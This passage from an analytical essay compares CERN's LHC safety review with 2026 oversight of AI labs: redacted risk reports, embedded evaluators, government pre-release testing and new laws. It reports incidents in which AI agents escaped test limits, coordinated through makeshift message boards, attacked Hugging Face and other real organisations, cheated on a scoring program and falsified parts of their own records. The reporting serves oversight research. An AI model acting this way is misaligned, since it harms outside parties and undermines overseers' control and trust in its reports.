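That is very close to one of Anthropic's thresholds, and the estimate is so uncertain that the true figure could easily be on either side. Six weeks earlier, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company had relied partly on the finding that AI had not caused a lasting doubling of the pace. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the study as her colleagues' work, thought Anthropic already seemed to have crossed the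 threshold.

On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered what Anthropic had written about this danger in August. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research by a large amount, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had seen the private version, calculated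 from its figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out how close the company was to the threshold and how unsure it was. Johnson could trace how CERN's wording became more definite because all of CERN's documents were public. But nobody could have compared Anthropic's two versions unless Anthropic had shown them the private one.

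METR also published the review late, twelve weeks after the report, whereas CERN released the SPC's review on the same day as the documents it covered. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training two more unreleased models in the meantime, between August and October.

### What readers lose when a company redacts

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's November assessment, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR was free to share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

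Anthropic redacted material mainly to protect trade secrets. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, accepted that it had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. In the statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would add to the danger METR was worried about. He may well be right, but the argument is convenient for the company because it presents commercial secrecy as a safety measure, and outsiders can't judge it without seeing the redacted details.

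METR reported that it had seen no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress, which matters a great deal for how dangerous the next few years could be. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz points out. Readers therefore have to decide whether to trust METR's finding without being able to check it, whereas physicists could rework Giddings and Mangano's numbers.

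Readers have more evidence about the speed-up itself. METR published an estimate that Anthropic's scores on a capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Readers can weigh those explanations, but they can't repeat the tests on the unreleased models.

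Withholding information is easier to justify when it could help someone make a weapon. But without it, a reader can't tell whether a biology test was hard enough, or whether the weaknesses Anthropic found in a model would hold back a competent team. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, published a pilot review of the earlier risk report. It is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report, but needs Anthropic's approval to publish the results. SecureBio therefore has less freedom to speak about these weapons, the subject on which the public can see least, than METR has on other subjects.

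Companies also withhold details of their security and monitoring that an attacker could use. Without these details, readers can't check whether the monitoring works, and a general assurance that a company monitors its agents doesn't reveal vulnerabilities like those found in two three-week tests. In one, a METR employee tried to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR described a similar test at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, that also found new vulnerabilities.

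One entry in the contents list of Anthropic's February report reads only "[Appendix redacted]". Readers don't know the appendix's subject, so they can't guess which reason for the redaction applies. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research and gave more information about what was missing, disclosing that its copy had five passages the public version lacked.

Information that belongs to other people raises a different problem, because the reviewers may not see it either. METR's newest agreement with Anthropic does not give METR access to customers' data or legally privileged material. Customers have a right to privacy, but METR will have to take Anthropic's word for some of what those customers do with the company's models.

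The companies' caution about sharing secrets is at least partly justified. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier in the year and later probed its public systems. The key was only for public models, and METR believed that the attackers had not reached any sensitive information. But every organisation that receives a developer's secrets gives attackers another place to steal them from.

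### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google have also let METR examine more than their published documents. Both companies, along with Anthropic and Meta, gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR could also see the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. METR wanted to know what harm AI agents could do inside these companies, why they might try, and whether they would have the opportunity.

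METR wrote a private report for each company. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's summary, the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the public report. Redactions seem to have mattered much less than in November. METR said that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions.

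The closest equivalent for Google to Anthropic's reviewed risk reports is a METR report that covers only misalignment. Google DeepMind's framework requires safety cases, but outsiders can check them only if the company shares them.

OpenAI sets out its conclusions mainly in system cards and announcements such as the one about Astra. It has also begun to write safety cases for models during training and internal use. The four claims that it has asked Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, to assess give a good idea of the argument:

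1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert the company's intentions.
2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
3. The models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

The last claim is important because, if a model can hide its reasoning, finding no attempts is weaker evidence that it made none. Apollo will have access to training data, records of flagged behaviour and some unreleased models, so it can test the claims without relying only on OpenAI's summary.

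Outside testers used to have less information. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered a list of questions intended to rule out misleading results. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) records that the answers made METR more confident. A company would take a considerable risk by lying to a tester in writing, but METR still had to trust answers it could not check.

### Evaluators inside the companies

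An embedded evaluator works inside a developer and has continuing access to its models and staff. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for the idea. Until recently, outsiders often tested a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a dangerous model internally long before anyone outside sees it. Safety also depends partly on monitoring and procedures that a test of the finished model doesn't cover, and Anthropic's missing classifiers are an example of a failure in that area.

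Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters story published by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They have no access to the models' architecture, customer data or privileged material. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly question these redactions without revealing the redacted content.

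Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. McCandlish explained that the work on METR's November assessment began well before the September commitment and was separate from it, so the assessment does not test the new terms.

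Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

- At the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is at this level.
- At the middle level, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
- At the highest, METR's level, evaluators have employee-like access with similar publication rights to those at the middle level.

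Anthropic also announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially. METR's unpaid reviews fit that rule well. Accenture fits it less well because it makes money by helping businesses and governments use AI and has made a very large joint commitment with the company it will evaluate.

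OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms differ a good deal.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December; cannot publish results on internal-only models |
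| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Sets its own priorities within the access OpenAI agrees to |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

OpenAI's pilot gives assessors less access than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts his phrase "employee level" with the more restrictive pilot. Transluce, one of the assessors, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of organisations and was glad the work was happening, but thought OpenAI appeared to be retreating from the pledge. He also thought Goodfire's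 part looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can approve the members of some assessment teams and choose which employees those teams talk to. Transluce says OpenAI's approval of its staff is a check for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which any company would want before giving outsiders access.

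The limits on conversations with staff are harder to defend. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, which might deter an employee with bad news about a project. Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

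Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, so the most worrying findings could stay hidden. If Transluce examined a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back because of its test results, the public would not learn the findings unless OpenAI released the model. Otherwise, Transluce controls its own report, though OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI turned down.

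Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. This is the closest OpenAI has come to CERN's arrangement, in which outside scientists reported to a body above the laboratory's management. But CERN published what its scientists wrote, whereas at OpenAI only the committee will be able to compare the full findings with the public version.

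## What do governments test before release, and what can they stop?

METR, Apollo and the other outside evaluators need a developer's permission to examine its models. A government could pass a law to give its own testers access, but Britain and the United States have so far relied on agreements with the companies. Each country has a public body that tests models before release, but neither can block a release. Even so, the US government held up models from both Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026.

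### Testing by agreement

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), created in 2023, routinely tests leading models before public release. Developers give it access voluntarily, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, so a company can refuse without breaking any law.

The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. It announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI focuses on national security risks and can test models in classified settings. Developers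 often give it versions with weaker safeguards or none, which shows what a model could do for someone who got around its safeguards.

In June 2026, President Trump gave this voluntary system more structure with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He told several agencies to design a framework through which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as covered, using a classified test of hacking ability. A model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon would apparently not qualify. Under the order, this framework also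 cannot be used to create a compulsory licence for new models.

The White House finished the framework on 3 August but did not disclose the document, the tests or the date when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The document was still secret in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Companies publish their own frameworks, however vague, so outsiders know more about what OpenAI has promised to test for than about what the government has promised to test for.

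### What AISI found in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and claimed it was too powerful for general release. A company might exaggerate such a claim to advertise its model, so an outside test was valuable. AISI had early access, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, and its results came out within a week.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. No model could complete the expert-level versions before April 2025, but Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time.

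AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. To take it over, an attacker has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all of them in three of its ten attempts, the first time any model had done so. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. From these figures, its average in the seven failed attempts works out at about 18 steps:

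(10 × 22 − 3 × 32) ÷ 7 ≈ 18

So when Mythos Preview failed, it usually got only a little further than Opus 4.6's average. Most of its lead came from the three attempts it finished. Ten attempts is also a small sample, and three successes would be unsurprising if the model's true success rate were anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

The simulated network had no defenders trying to stop the attack, and Mythos Preview faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so AISI didn't conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial ones.

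The scores may also have been too low, because AISI limited how much computing the model could use in each attempt, and performance was still improving at that limit. A month later, the April results already understated what Mythos Preview could do. AISI tested a newer version with the same name, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

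AISI did not say whether Anthropic should release Mythos Preview. It advised organisations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep good logs. It has run some of the same tests since 2023, so it could compare the model with many earlier ones, and its results supported Anthropic's claim. The programmer Willison (2026) treated these results as independent confirmation in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*.

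### A less welcome result for OpenAI

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. AISI reported on 28 September that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such an attack reaches its victim through software or a supplier that the victim trusts. The Next Web reported rates of 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's software for blocking dangerous hacking requests switched off.

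OpenAI had reported that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's staff, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

Both organisations may be right, because they tested different situations, which is a good reason to let someone other than the developer design some of the tests. But AISI published its finding 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra, so customers who read only OpenAI's announcement would have had the wrong impression of at least one risk.

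The testers face some of the same dangers as the developers. During one of AISI's routine hacking evaluations, an agent behaved in ways that AISI had not sanctioned. AISI published an incident report, and on 1 October it described changes it had made to its security.

### How the US government held up two releases

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners. Before the launch, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. None had found a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

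Three days after the launch, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including US residents and Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor problem because several weaker models found the same flaws and every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. By Anthropic's account, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The government lifted the order on 30 June,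 and Fable was available again the next day.

Pre-deployment testing had not prevented the release, and a report from another company led to the suspension. Government testers became important again when Anthropic wanted its models back.

The government has not published its order, but according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), it most likely relied on a 2018 export control law. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain activities. The department has regularly used this power over sales of computer chips to China, but never so broadly. It is also a strange tool for the purpose, because a company that could verify citizenship could have kept selling the model to Americans, who can misuse it too.

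Anthropic obeyed but objected to the process. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". Because only Anthropic has explained the evidence publicly, outsiders can't judge whether the government overreacted.

Less than two weeks after the order, the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, though it said this was not how it preferred to release models. The request was more cautious than OpenAI's framework required, because by OpenAI's account GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached the framework's Critical level for hacking. Fortune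 (2026) reported that the model had found the beginnings of attacks on Firefox and Chrome but had not produced a working one.

CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, about two weeks after the limited release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). This is the best evidence that government testing has changed a release, though Altman may have meant changes to the model, its safeguards or the launch plans. AISI has also worked with developers to fix weaknesses before release, which can improve a product without delaying it.

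Administration officials disagree about whether the government approves models. After the Fable order ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A week later, a White House official told reporters that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes this denial alongside a source who said OpenAI had received a green light. The official was right that the June executive order doesn't require permission. But OpenAI had just seen the government shut down a competitor's best models, so it had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

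### Less for the public and less for Britain

In June, Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies implemented the executive order, according to the *Wall Street Journal* story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause lasted well beyond the summer. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* describes CAISI, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as a small office that had no permanent leader and no longer published its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear politicians could soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the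 president could bring it more money and influence.

AISI still publishes results, but it has lost early access to some models. Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1, which launched on 1 September for American organisations only. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

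A US official defended this as normal policy for models from American companies, and there is a reasonable case for securing American systems before a dangerous model goes abroad. AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models. The result is unfortunate for the public, though, because the Americans have stopped publishing and the British, who still publish, may have to wait for models that the Americans can already access.

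### What the law requires

The European Union has the strongest powers on paper. Its AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and access to a model, and can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the company if it refuses. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

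A company doesn't need the Commission's approval before a release, so the Commission will mostly use these powers afterwards. It chooses its own experts, so they are more independent than an auditor the developer hires. But the public may not learn much from their work, since the Commission has to protect trade secrets.

California's Senate Bill 53 relies more on publication. Large developers must publish their frameworks and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. They can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and why. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The law doesn't require them to hire an auditor, and it doesn't give the state power to approve or refuse a release.

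New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows the Californian law closely. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee them.

Illinois has gone further on outside checks with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. If developers hire their own auditors, as companies do for their accounts, an auditor might hesitate to write a damning report for fear of losing a valuable client. An annual audit would also come too late to affect most releases, because developers bring out several models a year. It could still catch a lasting failure in a company's procedures, such as Anthropic leaving classifiers off for its contractors for almost a year.

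Congress could override some of these state laws before then. In June, the law firm Pillsbury (2026) described a bipartisan draft bill that would temporarily override certain state AI rules.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would require developers to give the NSA access to the most powerful models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to test for serious dangers from hacking and from chemical, biological or radiological weapons. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model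 anyway. That would prevent officials from blocking a model by doing nothing, but it would also let an untested model through if the NSA had too few staff. The bill is still in committee.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for safety.

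The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. The Associated Press reports that Trump called for "tremendous self-policing" and that his administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies. The companies hire the auditors, and the accord gives the public no legal right to read the auditors' findings. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, told the AP that the role of government testers is unclear if companies are also arranging their own evaluations.

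A board committee could still be useful if the auditor reported to it directly and the chief executive couldn't dismiss the auditor, but those details are up to each company.

### Government powers compared with CERN's

CERN's Council didn't need a new law or the management's consent to order a second opinion or to stop the LHC from starting. The table compares its powers with those of the bodies that oversee AI.

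| Body | How it gets the evidence | Can it stop a start or a release? | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN Council | Authority over the management | Yes, before the start | A record of its decisions |
| Scientific Policy Committee (SPC) | Request from the Council's President | No, it advises | Its full review |
| UK institute | Agreement with the developer | No | Some test results |
| US testing centre | Agreement with the developer | No | Very little since June 2026 |
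| US Commerce Department | Other agencies and companies | In effect, through export controls | Not the order itself |
| European Commission | Legal power to demand it | Yes, mainly after release | Limited by trade secrecy |

Like the SPC, AISI has expertise but no power to stop anything. It does more original work than the SPC's panel did, because it runs its own experiments. But the SPC stated whether the LHC was safe and reported to a body that could act. AISI reports what a model can do, and the British government has no authority over an American company's decision to release the model. The EU's arrangement is closer to CERN's, because its AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts that can warn the Commission about a dangerous model, and the Commission can then act.

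If the LHC had been able to make a dangerous black hole, the power to switch it off afterwards would have been useless. A government can do more about an AI model after release, as long as the model runs on computers the developer controls. Anthropic could disable Fable within hours, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

CERN's member states also shared authority, so no single government could withhold the safety documents from the other states' scientists. A dangerous AI model may put people everywhere at risk, but the White House was able to ask American companies to make Britain's testers wait.

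## How did each side's safety judgments hold up afterwards?

The LHC ran on and off from 2009 until its shutdown in 2026, and none of the four feared disasters happened. The reviewers had predicted this, but a clean record does little to show that their review was good. Suppose they had missed a danger with a 1% chance of destroying the Earth over those years. That would be an outrageous risk, yet 99 times out of 100 nothing would have gone wrong. Someone who began by thinking it equally likely that the review was sound or that it had missed such a danger would end up barely more confident in it:

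0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 50.3%

The clean record is even weaker evidence about black holes. Under Giddings and Mangano's worst-case assumptions, a black hole trapped inside the Earth would take tens of thousands of years to become dangerous, so nobody would have noticed it yet. The collider's early runs were also at lower energies than the reviewers had considered. It first ran at up to 8 TeV and came close to its design energy of 14 TeV only in 2015, as Johnson notes.

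### What the LHC's data added

Physicists learned more by testing individual steps of the safety argument. In 2011 CERN added a short study to the LSAG report to follow up on the group's promise to test the thermal model behind its strangelet estimate. CERN said the first heavy-ion data had confirmed the key ingredients of that estimate.

The study dealt with multi-strange baryons, relatives of the proton that contain more than one strange quark. If the LHC had made far more of them than expected, the LSAG would have had to recalculate its limit. But the ratio of these baryons to pions, which are much lighter and more common, was similar to the ratio at RHIC. This is good evidence for the LSAG's method because the group had specified the test before anyone had the data.

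The two largest LHC experiments, ATLAS and CMS, have also searched for microscopic black holes and found none. They looked mainly for the burst of particles that a black hole should give off as it evaporates. Their results count against theories in which the LHC has enough energy to make black holes. But a stable, neutral black hole would leave the detector without any such burst, so these searches don't directly test the case that Giddings and Mangano worried about. They haven't confirmed Hawking radiation either, since there was no black hole to observe.

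### The accidents that engineers missed

CERN and its partners were worse at judging the safety of ordinary hardware. In 2007, a magnet unit built by Fermilab blew apart during a test. Fermilab's director said he and his colleagues were "dumbfounded" to have missed the fault, which had also gone unnoticed in four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002.

A worse accident followed on 19 September 2008, the day after the CERN Council congratulated everyone involved on the LHC's successful start. A faulty electrical connection led to damage to 53 magnet units. According to Johnson, the accident tore magnets from their floor bolts and released six tons of helium into the tunnel within minutes. CERN at first called it a "leak", but the physicist Sean Carroll thought "explosion" was more accurate.

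These accidents don't show that the physicists were wrong about strangelets or black holes. The cosmic-ray argument relied on what had already happened to the Earth and the stars, and a bad electrical connection at CERN couldn't change that. The engineers had no such record and had to get many separate parts right. But the 2007 failure is a warning against trusting a conclusion just because several groups of experts have reviewed it.

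### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI misjudged whether it could safely test its models. It had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. It assumed that the agents, copies of the models working on separate tasks, could neither reach the internet freely nor cooperate with each other. OpenAI says in its technical report that its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time.

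Both assumptions were false. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

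Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI received. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a makeshift message board and gaining internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to one of the hacking tests, but the staff on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. A week later, the agents' activity brought down an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, but the leaders handling the problem hadn't understood how important the agents' messages were. The agents had a new message board by the next day.

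Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. An alert about OpenAI's internal systems on 19 July prompted the investigation that linked OpenAI to the break-in. Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and found that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

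OpenAI had misjudged both the models and their test environment. The environment contained flaws OpenAI didn't know about, and the company wasn't running its usual monitoring of the models' reasoning there. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company's current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

The models were also more likely to break rules than OpenAI had realised. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the attack. Many agents looked for ways to cheat when they couldn't find a solution. OpenAI later found that prohibited probing and unauthorised communication had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. The evidence was therefore in its records before the July tests, but its staff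 needed hindsight and an improved monitor to find it.

A faulty connection at the LHC could wreck magnets, but it couldn't make a strangelet more likely. An AI model, however, can search for weaknesses in the system that contains it, so misjudging the model makes any mistake about that system more dangerous.

The incident is weaker evidence about OpenAI's decisions to release models, because a research model that the company never intended to release did most of the damage. In later tests, the tendency to attack computer systems fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI used ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part without its usual safeguards, and OpenAI released that model publicly on 9 July, while the tests were under way.

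OpenAI had judged Sol to be below its Critical threshold for hacking. The attack doesn't prove that judgment wrong, because another model led it and hundreds of agents pooled their work. But it raises the question of whether the threshold, which describes what a model can do, also covers a large group of agents working together.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. The three wrote a 91-page report, while OpenAI's own ran to 37 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They were first given two days at OpenAI. The company invited them back twice, the second time because they had said their data were incomplete, and they had six days in total and about 1,300 transcripts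 of agents' work. They had so much material that they had to let AI agents do much of the analysis, although those agents were often unreliable.

OpenAI described attempts to look up solutions online as a primary cause of the attack on Hugging Face. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up their message board. The agents then attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, because they wrongly believed it would check how they had obtained the answers.

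The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The changes were small, but investigators and developers both rely on such records to find out what a model did.

OpenAI limited what the investigators could examine, leaving out the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's response. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of why its staff let the tests continue after the warnings, and that decision is the part of the episode most relevant to how well the company judges its own safety.

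OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators said they had noted every redaction important to their conclusions. They admitted that worries about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders had affected some decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence given to America's transport accident investigators.

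OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it trains or tests them with tools. After one of the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Pausing is therefore the default, whereas in June staff had apparently needed a good reason to stop a test. OpenAI is also training models to stop safely when a task is impossible. It later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for not reliably keeping to what it was authorised to do, so stronger external controls had evidently not fixed the models' own behaviour.

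### How Anthropic changed its explanation

Anthropic began checking its hacking tests two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. The models did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests.

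By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed the break-ins. In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. The table uses the company's descriptions of all four.

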